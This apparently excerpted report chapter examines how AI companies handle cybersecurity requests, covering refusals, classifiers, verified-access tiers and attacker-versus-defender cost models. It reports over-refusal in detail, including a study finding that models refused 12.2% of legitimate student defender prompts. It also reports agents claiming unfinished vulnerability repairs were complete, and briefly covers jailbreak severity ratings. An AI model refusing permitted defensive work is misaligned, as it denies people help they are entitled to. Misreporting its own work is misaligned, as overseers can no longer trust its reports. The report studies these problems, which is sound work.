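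OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories also differ. OpenAI sorted the requests in its hacking cases under headings such as "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity", with a link to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). OpenAI calls these headings the LLM ATT&CK framework, but they are not MITRE's techniques. Anthropic's similarly named LLM ATT&CK Navigator uses MITRE's identifiers, so adding the two companies' figures would mix different kinds of categories.

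No company sees everything an attacker asks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Someone could ask one company's chatbot about Wizard Spider and use another's to write malware, and only the second company would have much reason to ban them. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

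Questions about threat groups are also the hardest kind of misuse to notice. Model-written code can turn up on a victim's computer, where investigators may recognise its style. For example, Microsoft found emojis and chatty comments in malware from a North Korean group. An answer about Wizard Spider leaves no such trace. The question looks like one from Alder Vale's staff, so it alone would rarely get an account banned. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't ask such questions.

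A company could get a usable estimate from records it already has. Reviewers could take a random sample of conversations from accounts the company banned for hacking, including accounts with little detail, and sort each request into one of the five levels of output. The company would then know how many of these accounts asked about a threat group, and whether they did so before requesting code or instead of it. It would also need a sample from ordinary accounts for comparison. If banned accounts asked such questions no more often than hospital security staff do, the questions would not help identify attackers.

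## Refusals and access for verified defenders

An AI company often can't tell whether a question about the threat group Wizard Spider came from an attacker or from a hospital's security staff. Its model can answer fully, answer in general terms or refuse. For riskier requests, such as code for a test attack, the company can also ask people to prove who they are.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train models to decline certain requests, and these refusals can look like ordinary replies. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and can block them regardless of how the model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors the model's internal calculations as it writes. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops showing the reply while a separate check runs.

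Companies also review whole accounts, because someone can split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several conversations. When OpenAI judges an account higher-risk, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. Anthropic may warn a user, slow their access or suspend them.

| Source of the refusal | What it examines | What the user sees |
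|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The conversation | A reply that declines all or part of the request |
| A classifier | Requests, replies and sometimes the model's internal activity | A warning, an error, a delay or an answer from a different model |
| Account review | Activity across many conversations | More refusals, slower service or a suspended account |

What a user can do about a refusal depends on whether it came from the model or a classifier. If the model declines, an analyst at Alder Vale can explain the request and may get a better answer. Explaining may not help with a classifier, which can react to something earlier in the conversation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude Code had simple follow-up messages blocked for this reason and had to start again. During an incident, Alder Vale's analyst would then have to paste in all the logs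 again.

### Answers that stay general

A model can decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May of a user asking for working code that exploits a published vulnerability. For an ordinary user, a classifier might block the conversation, or GPT-5.5 might decline to write the exploit and instead offer rules for searching logs, a guide to the fix and a program that looks for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the exploit and a practice server to run it on. When the user then asks to try it on a live system, only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, accepts the request.

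The general answer is enough for someone checking whether their systems are at risk, but it is less useful to someone who has to prove that a fix works, because that usually means trying the attack. If Alder Vale's staff ask for a script to set off their ransomware alarm, a model could instead describe the file changes the alarm should detect and suggest a published test.

A general answer can do harm if it looks complete, because a planner may not realise that the model has left something out of an exercise or a list of techniques. The model should therefore state what it has omitted and why.

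### Four kinds of rule

A company can base its refusals on the topic, how much operational detail the answer would contain, the person's stated intent, or their verified identity. The table applies each rule separately to the five levels of output.

| Level | Topic | Operational detail | Stated intent | Verified identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming a group | Refuses a question that a search engine can answer | Answers | Answers unless the person admits to planning an attack | Makes people apply for public facts |
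| 2. Mapping behaviour to techniques | Refuses staff who are investigating an intrusion | Answers | Same as level 1 | Delays staff who haven't applied in advance |
| 3. Writing an exercise scenario | Refuses | Answers without commands | Same as level 1 | Adds paperwork to a discussion exercise |
| 4. Supplying a working procedure | Refuses | Refuses, even for the hospital's own test | Answers anyone with a good cover story | Answers approved testers |
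| 5. Carrying out the attack through an agent | Refuses | Refuses | Answers the same liars, who could now cause an intrusion | Answers approved testers, who could still attack the wrong system |

A rule based on topic is simple, but it treats a request for a group's name the same as a request for ransomware. A rule based on operational detail follows the levels much more closely. Its main weakness is that an attacker can ask for harmless-looking pieces and assemble them elsewhere, as the Russian-speaking malware developer described by OpenAI probably did.

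Refusing requests based on stated intent mostly blocks people who are careless or unusually honest. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's tests, models answered at least 90% of requests that concealed a malicious purpose. Still, refusing someone who announces a plan to extort a hospital does not hinder legitimate users.

Identity checks add information that the request can't provide, but they take time and don't show who owns the machine or what the person will do with the answer. It therefore makes sense to use them only for the fourth and fifth levels.

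Anthropic's published rules for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, combine several of these approaches.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
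| Low-risk dual use | Identifying systems, networks or people from public sources | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, disaster planning, high-level descriptions of cyber activity | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as evading security software to test it. It prohibits these activities because they help attackers much more than defenders. The company also deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin". A stricter classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

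### Refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, measured how often models make such mistakes with real requests. The researchers analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. They treated all the requests as legitimate. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

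The researchers compared prompts that contained any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", with prompts that contained none. They also looked for signs that the user was claiming to be authorised, such as "blue team", the usual term for defenders. The prompt counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompts | Approximate number | Refused |
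|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 120 | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 2,270 | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation | 130 | 21.8% |
| Not claiming authorisation | 2,260 | 11.6% |
| With attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation | 10 | 50.0% |
| With attack vocabulary but no such claim | 110 | 28.7% |

The 50% figure therefore seems to represent about five refusals out of ten prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. The difference for attack vocabulary is based on more data and is too large to be due to chance. But nearly nine in ten refused prompts contained none of the 11 words, so avoiding those words would not have prevented most refusals.

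Campbell and colleagues confirmed this by training programs to predict which prompts the models had refused. A program given only the attack words and the claims of authorisation ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program given embeddings of the whole prompt did so 83% of the time. The models evidently refused prompts based on how closely they resembled harmful ones, and a defender's questions about an attack naturally resemble an attacker's.

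Refusal rates also varied by task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems (making them more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

None of the study's eight task categories covers naming threat groups or mapping techniques. Log analysis is probably the closest to mapping, and the models refused none of those requests.

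### How far the study can be trusted

The comparisons are observational. The prompts without attack words were different questions from students doing different things, although the paper's summary calls them "semantically equivalent". Someone who wants an attack tool may be more likely to mention a competition to justify it, so the request for the tool, rather than the mention of a competition, could have caused the refusal. One student wanted a program, for team training, that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

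To test whether the claims themselves mattered, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite refused prompts to leave the claims out. The refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 29 refusals to 18. This is better evidence, but models don't always give the same answer twice. If the researchers resent only the refused prompts, the rate could only fall or stay the same, even if removing the claims made no difference. Sending the original wording again would have shown how much of the drop was chance.

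The refusal counts are also uncertain because a program made them by searching the replies for typical phrases. One of these, "could be used for", also appears in helpful answers that carry a warning. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand to check the program. The program flagged 50% as refusals, the researchers labelled 35% as refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 replies the program flagged were real refusals, as were 5 of the 100 it didn't flag.

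Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. However, the program flagged only about 12% of all replies, so the checked sample must have contained an unusually high share of flagged ones. Applying both error rates to the full set gives:

291 × 0.65 + 2,099 × 0.05 ≈ 294 refusals, or 12.3%

The overcounting and the missed refusals cancel out almost exactly. But the rate of missed refusals comes from only five replies, so allowing for chance, the true refusal rate could be roughly 10% to 18%.

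All three models date from 2024, so the 12.2% rate comes from older models answering students under pressure. Today's rate for hospital staff could be higher or lower.

### What newer models refuse

OpenAI has published figures for more recent models, with and without Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two levels of verified access. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the system-level safeguards, which "can also block legitimate defensive work", but doesn't change the model's training. The table shows the share of requests that each model completed.

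| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a test exploit for a vulnerability | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Imitating attackers to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced attack requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | — | 3.5% |

Removing the system-level safeguards raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for test exploits by 85 percentage points, so those safeguards had caused most of the refusals. For advanced requests, such as getting around a login, removing the safeguards made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse such requests less often, completed 95% of the advanced requests.

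These are the company's own tests, and most of the requests are for work it deliberately restricts. The 2.4% completion rate therefore doesn't imply a false refusal rate of 97.6%, or show how often Astra refuses an ordinary question about an incident. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, which suggests that the problem persisted beyond the 2024 models. Sending the competition's prompts to current models, with and without verified access, would show how much has changed.

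### One attacker among a thousand

Even a modest false refusal rate affects many people when attackers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask a model one security question and that one of them is malicious. (The real share is unknown.) At a false refusal rate of 12.2%, the model turns away about 122 of the 999 legitimate askers:

999 × 0.122 ≈ 122

It stops at most one attacker. If *m* is the share of askers who are malicious, *f* the false refusal rate and *d* the share of attackers that the model refuses, the number of legitimate people refused for each attacker refused is:

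f × (1 − m) / (m × d)

The table assumes that the model refuses every attacker, which is the best case.

| Malicious askers | Legitimate people refused per 1,000 askers | Attackers refused per 1,000 askers | Legitimate people refused per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 122 | 0.1 | 1,220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 122 | 1 | 122 |
| 1 in 100 | 121 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 110 | 100 | 1.1 |

Real attackers can reword their questions. If neutral wording gets nine out of ten of them past the refusal, the ratio of 122 rises to about 1,220. A refused attacker may also find the answer elsewhere, so a refusal doesn't necessarily prevent an attack.

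A high ratio can still be acceptable if the request is dangerous enough. Refusing 122 hospital employees might be worthwhile if it stops one automated intrusion, especially if the employees can get approval and try again. It would not be worthwhile just to keep one criminal from learning the name Wizard Spider, which the criminal can look up.

The same arithmetic limits what a company can conclude from a refusal. In the example, at most one of the 123 refused people is an attacker, or 0.8%. A defender who asks ten questions, each with an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, has a 73% chance of at least one refusal:

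1 − 0.878^10 ≈ 0.73

A company that suspended every user who triggered one block would therefore suspend mostly defenders. Anthropic's policy rightly says that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Verified access lets AI companies refuse fewer defenders without relaxing the rules for everyone. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan for broad access after identity checks with Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations. By the autumn, both companies were accepting applications to tiered access schemes.

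OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's help page gives different rules for different models.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Secure programming and general defensive work | Malware analysis, incident response, writing detection rules | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research |
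| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

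A defender with Blue access must therefore choose between the newest models with standard safeguards and older ones that refuse less. Most Blue users also cannot get the 92% that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra with Blue, because the model now refuses Blue users less only if their organisation also has Red approval.

Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Organisations describe their security work and go through a separate review. Approved access takes effect only after an administrator enables it, and users may have to switch it on for each request. They may use it only for their own organisation's work, on systems they own or have permission to test.

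In May, OpenAI said it would still block verified users from activities including credential theft, hiding from defenders, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Its current policy prohibits any work that exceeds the user's authorisation, and some safeguards remain even with Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, released on November 5, that the company trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of concern about misuse.

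### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. They cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, adversary emulation, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
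| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, secure login | Also evidence of testing experience or a security programme, and background checks on staff | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
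| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It also warns that the safeguards may still block permitted work.

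Alder Vale would need Red Team Access to have Claude carry out an emulation of Wizard Spider. If the hospital hires an outside firm to do it, the firm has to apply and get separate approval to work for clients.

Among the five sample requests, the script that renames dummy files to test an alarm is harder to classify because it could count as work on detection rules, which Defense Access covers, or as adversary emulation, which it doesn't. Verified access changes which requests are allowed, but someone still has to decide whether a particular request qualifies.

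### Whether naming and mapping need special access

Neither company's published rules require special access for naming groups or mapping reported behaviour to techniques. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 doesn't mention ATT&CK, but its benign category includes high-level descriptions of cyber activity, which would cover a question about Wizard Spider. Log analysis, threat hunting and incident response are on the same list, so mapping should be allowed too. Disaster planning covers most tabletop exercises.

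OpenAI doesn't mention threat intelligence in its table of tiers. Its standard access covers "generalized blue teaming", or general defensive work, which seems to include naming and mapping.

Mapping can become more sensitive when the evidence is a malware sample instead of a written report. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign for Fable 5, but an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt this work for users without verified access. Both companies also list malware analysis among the main uses of their lower verified tier. Analysts who regularly analyze malware should probably apply for verified access, though they shouldn't need approval just to paste in a report.

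Questions about a target get stricter treatment than questions about a group. Anthropic puts identifying systems, networks or people from public sources in its low-risk category, and blocks a large fraction of requests in that category. A request to find Alder Vale's public-facing servers is therefore more likely to be blocked than a request to profile Wizard Spider. This is sensible, because answering the first request would provide information that a group profile leaves out.

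The model may refuse a question that the published rules allow, because Anthropic expects its safety margin to stop some benign requests. The rules don't give a refusal rate for threat intelligence. A developer could measure one by sending the model a few thousand ordinary questions about threat groups and attack techniques and counting how many the model refuses or the classifiers block.

### Small teams

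One objection to verified access is that it favours organisations that are already well protected. A large bank can easily show certificates, background checks and a named testing team. A hospital with two security staff may have none of these, even though it may need more help. Anthropic excludes users on its free plan, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

The lower tiers partly address this objection. Individuals can apply to both, and Anthropic doesn't ask for professional certificates for Defense Access. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has public information about its services and at least two certified testers, and provides a recent reference or similar evidence of its work. In September, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, committing $1 billion to subsidised access,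 training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

On Anthropic's Team plan, verified access applies to every user in the organisation. If a small hospital such as Alder Vale chose this plan, its billing clerks would get the same relaxed safeguards as its security staff. The Enterprise plan would let the hospital limit verified access to certain roles.

Anthropic may also reject applicants for reasons unrelated to their honesty. It considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. In an older version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days, but that is little help to a hospital in the middle of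 an attack, so defenders should apply before they need access.

Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request, but a defensive agent responding to an intrusion may fail to complete a step and leave the system exposed. Telling the agent that it is authorised might even make it refuse more often, if current models react as those from 2024 did. Access that the company has granted to the account is more dependable than a statement of authorisation in the prompt, but the agent should still report any step that a refusal prevented.

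### Stolen accounts

A verified account is worth stealing because it has fewer restrictions, and Astra's system card lists compromised trusted users among the threats that OpenAI plans for. As a made-up example, suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and that verification rejects 99% of attackers and 10% of legitimate applicants. About one approved user in 90,000 is then an impostor. If criminals also steal one approved account in 10,000, stolen accounts outnumber impostors by nine to one. Once the identity checks work well, protecting the accounts matters more than making the checks stricter.

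This explains why both companies require so much account security. OpenAI removes an individual's access if they no longer have a qualifying security key. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods even for its lowest tier, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys for programs. Monitoring for misuse and limits on the number of users reduce the damage when these measures fail.

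The checks can also fail. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it found a technical fault in its verification process, and asked those users to reapply. A security key offers little protection against an approved employee who misuses the model, or against an intruder who already controls that employee's computer. Some activities therefore need to stay blocked for everyone, including verified users.

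### Open-weight alternatives

Campbell and colleagues also argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can switch to an open-weight model that does not refuse, while a hospital is likely to use a company's restricted service.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* replies with the idea of a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before the most powerful attack capabilities become widely available. On this argument, restrictions that work only for a time are still useful, as long as defenders use that time to fix their systems. But the argument applies only to capabilities that freely available models lack, and those models can already name Wizard Spider.

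Anthropic applies the same logic to finding vulnerabilities. For Fable 5, the company tries to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, and allows much of the rest. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been rated severe, but it would now score zero because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

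A company that uses this standard has to keep updating the comparison, or it will continue refusing defenders help that attackers can get for free. Comparing only with models that people can already download would also make it harder for several companies to loosen their safeguards together, each citing the others as justification.

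## Weighing attacker uplift against defensive value

Any rule about what a model may answer will lead it to help some attackers and refuse some defenders. To choose between rules, a company has to weigh the harm done by the attackers it helps against the benefit to defenders.

### A simple comparison

For a given kind of request, answering is worthwhile if the benefit is larger than the expected harm:

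expected harm = attackers reached × added chance of success × loss per success

benefit = defenders helped × value of the answer to each

Attacker uplift and defensive value should both count only what people wouldn't readily get elsewhere. A criminal who would have found Wizard Spider's name with a search engine gains nothing from the model's answer, and an analyst at Alder Vale who would have found it the same way saves only a few minutes. The analyst may also have fewer alternatives, since a criminal can switch to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, while a hospital may not let its staff do so.

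As an invented example, suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests about attack techniques, including one each from 10 attackers. A successful attack costs the victim $1 million, and a legitimate answer is worth $5. The benefit is:

9,990 × $5 = $49,950

If *p* is the added chance of success, the expected harm is 10 × *p* × $1 million. The two sides are equal when:

p = $49,950 / $10,000,000 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

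Answering is therefore worthwhile if it raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 5.4%, but not if it raises that chance to 6%. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Break-even added chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| 1 attacker instead of 10 | 5 |
| 100 attackers instead of 10 | 0.05 |
| Each legitimate answer worth $50 | 5 |
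| Each success costs $10 million | 0.05 |
| 100 attackers, and each success costs $10 million | 0.005 |

A tenfold error in any of these numbers moves the break-even point about tenfold, and a company is unlikely to know any of them well. It can't count attackers by counting malicious requests, because one person could have sent all ten, in which case the break-even point would be 5 points.

Trials with volunteers can't practically detect a small uplift. If 20% of people succeed without the model, detecting a gain of 0.5 percentage points would take about 100,000 people per group. A decision about a small uplift therefore has to rest partly on reasoning about what an attacker could do with the answer.

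The comparison also adds together different people's financial gains and losses. Saving thousands of analysts $5 each doesn't compensate a hospital whose records a gang encrypts, and a dollar figure may leave out harm to patients. Anyone who gives such losses extra weight can raise the loss per success, which lowers the break-even point.

### The five levels compared

The next table applies the comparison to each level of output, again with 10,000 requests and a loss of $1 million per success. All the numbers are invented. The table uses ten times as many attackers for the last two levels because most users of the banned accounts that Anthropic studied wanted working code.

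| Level | Attackers | Added chance, in percentage points | Value per legitimate answer | Expected harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming a group | 10 | 0.001 | $0.50 | $100 | $4,995 |
| 2. Mapping behaviour to techniques | 10 | 0.01 | $5 | $1,000 | $49,950 |
| 3. Writing an exercise scenario | 10 | 0.01 | $50 | $1,000 | $499,500 |
| 4. Supplying a working procedure | 100 | 1 | $50 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |
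| 5. Carrying out the attack through an agent | 100 | 10 | $200 | $10,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

At the first two levels, the added chance would have to be about 50 times larger than estimated to reverse the result. Nobody has measured that chance, but an error of that size seems unlikely because a group's name or a list of its techniques gives a criminal so little to act on. The value to defenders is also a guess, since the trials of AI assistance covered other security work.

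The last two results are less certain. The result for working procedures would reverse if an answer were worth $150 instead of $50. A large uplift at the fifth level is plausible because RAND's agent solved challenges that almost everyone in RAND's earlier trial had failed, but those challenges had no defenders.

### Turning expert guesses into expected harm

Some researchers have tried to estimate the harm in detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by SaferAI and published in December 2025, models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because the attacker must succeed at every ATT&CK tactic the attack requires.

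One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small companies through a software flaw, steal data and encrypt files. Without useful AI, the estimates are:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Even this baseline is very uncertain. The researchers estimated ten groups by starting with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs and multiplying by a series of fractions, such as the 29% of attacks that begin with a software flaw. Their ranges are 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 for attempts. Setting just these two numbers to their low ends changes the total to about $4 million, and setting them to their high ends changes it to about $1 billion.

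To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, or BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, then discussed and revised their answers. A program repeatedly drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values, which produced a spread of possible annual losses.

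The human experts did this only for ransomware against small companies. For the results across all nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, such as a malware specialist and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

With the best AI available in autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine risk models, most for amateur phishing. It rose further with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The estimates did not consistently show AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

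Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The formula the researchers used for such quantities gives an average of 13.5:

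(1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5

If a simulated expert then answers "most likely 11, between 8 and 14", the average is 11, and the expected harm falls even though the most likely number has risen.

Humans and Claude both made estimates for only one model, and their probabilities for it differed by less than 6% on average. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Neither set of estimates is a reliable standard. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and Claude sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI.

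The risk models can't be used to fill in the first three rows of the table above. The researchers considered CTIBench and MITRE's TACTL but used neither, so their estimates don't depend on whether an AI can name groups or map techniques. They used ATT&CK only for the list of steps. They also assumed that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders don't improve, and they left out the benefit to defenders.

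The researchers advise against basing decisions on their models' exact numbers. The models are more useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who disagree about ransomware can find out whether they differ over the number of gangs or the chance that a gang breaks in, and then look for evidence on that point.

AI companies' risk thresholds also focus on the upper levels. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholds that mostly concern automated attacks, complex malware and the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities. Amazon's threshold counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which is the same rule as counting only what attackers wouldn't get elsewhere. None of the listed thresholds weighs the harm against the value to defenders.

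### Agents that attack and repair

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave AI agents vulnerable software and asked them either to write an exploit or to repair the flaw. The study compared how well agents did these tasks by themselves, so it doesn't measure uplift for people.

The main tests used five pieces of software whose flaws had no public description or fix, so an agent was less likely to remember or look up the answer. Seven combinations of model and agent software had up to three hours per task. Predefined programs scored the results from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

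| Software | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher on two and attack on three. Which scored higher also varied by model. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair. Attack and repair had different scoring rules, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. In a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair scored higher.

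A larger test used 209 published memory flaws and counted plain successes.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only 3 more repairs. A better model may therefore help one side much more than the other, though this is only one pair of models. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than at attack, but that difference could be due to chance.

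In repeated contests, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then responded. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it could read the defender's changes, and it also won whenever the repair failed to build or broke the program. The rounds continued earlier sessions, so they aren't 117 independent tests, and Heldt and colleagues examined only five in detail. In a separate check, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 cases (18%) after the defender had stopped the first, although some of these repairs were unfinished.

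Defenders also can't rely on an agent's own report. In 9 of 12 checked cases on the unpublished flaws, an agent reported that its repair was complete when it had not earned full marks.

These results matter most for the fourth and fifth levels. An attacker needs only one working exploit, but a repair has to stop every exploit of the flaw without breaking the program. Naming Wizard Spider neither opens a hole in Alder Vale's network nor requires anyone to close one, so this comparison doesn't apply to it. The study also doesn't compare the value of a successful exploit with that of a successful repair. One good repair can protect everyone who installs it, while an exploit may work only until the repair is installed.

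### The older dispute over threat reports

The attacking agent did better partly because it could read the defender's work. Security companies have long argued about a similar problem, since a hacking group can read what they publish about it. *APT reports and OPSEC evolution* (2017), from a 2016 security conference, called such reports free answers for the groups they describe and argued that they helped attackers more than defenders. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and usually state-backed group.)

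Attackers read public threat reports, and MITRE's *Search Threat Vendor Data* (2025) lists this as a technique in ATT&CK. The group UNC3886 has replaced servers or files named in such reports, sometimes in under a week. Another group, Contagious Interview, opened accounts with threat intelligence companies to check whether the companies had noticed its servers. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* adds that members of the ransomware gang Conti discussed security companies' posts in messages that later leaked.

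It is harder to show that publication changes much. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) searched a year of traffic records from government networks for indicators of compromise published by two leading companies. These indicators are traces that attackers leave behind, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. About 248,000 of them appeared in the traffic within 50 days before or after publication, and 81% of those did not appear again once public.

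The chance of seeing an indicator on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. But sightings had peaked about 30 days earlier, so the drop may have continued an existing decline. The researchers also couldn't check which sightings were real attacks. They suggest that attackers may replace their servers early because they expect someone to expose them. If so, the general practice of publishing makes more work for attackers even when a particular report comes too late.

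When a group abandons a server whose address has been published, both sides of the dispute can cite the case as evidence. The group has had to set up a new server, but defenders can no longer find the group by looking for the old one. Reports about behaviour should stay useful for longer. Saha and colleagues explain that security researchers think attackers find it harder to change their techniques than their addresses. This favours publishing the kind of information that ATT&CK contains.

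Groups may also learn from reports about each other. According to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, the defence company BAE Systems found that some groups adopted tactics after it became public that other groups used them, but said it was hard to prove that the reports were the cause. A Columbia SIPA student report, *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), concluded that exposure harms most attackers too little to change their decisions and may make them more sophisticated.

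Language models add to the dispute because they can turn a report into code. Trend Micro tested this in 2025. Technology Magazine's *Trend Micro* reports that the result was only a draft that needed specialist skill to finish, and that the company still judged the benefits of publishing to far outweigh the risks. Trend Micro publishes such reports, so it has an interest in that conclusion. heise online's *Vibe malware* says the copy matched the original malware in every published detail, which would be more useful to a group that wants investigators to blame someone else than to a beginner.

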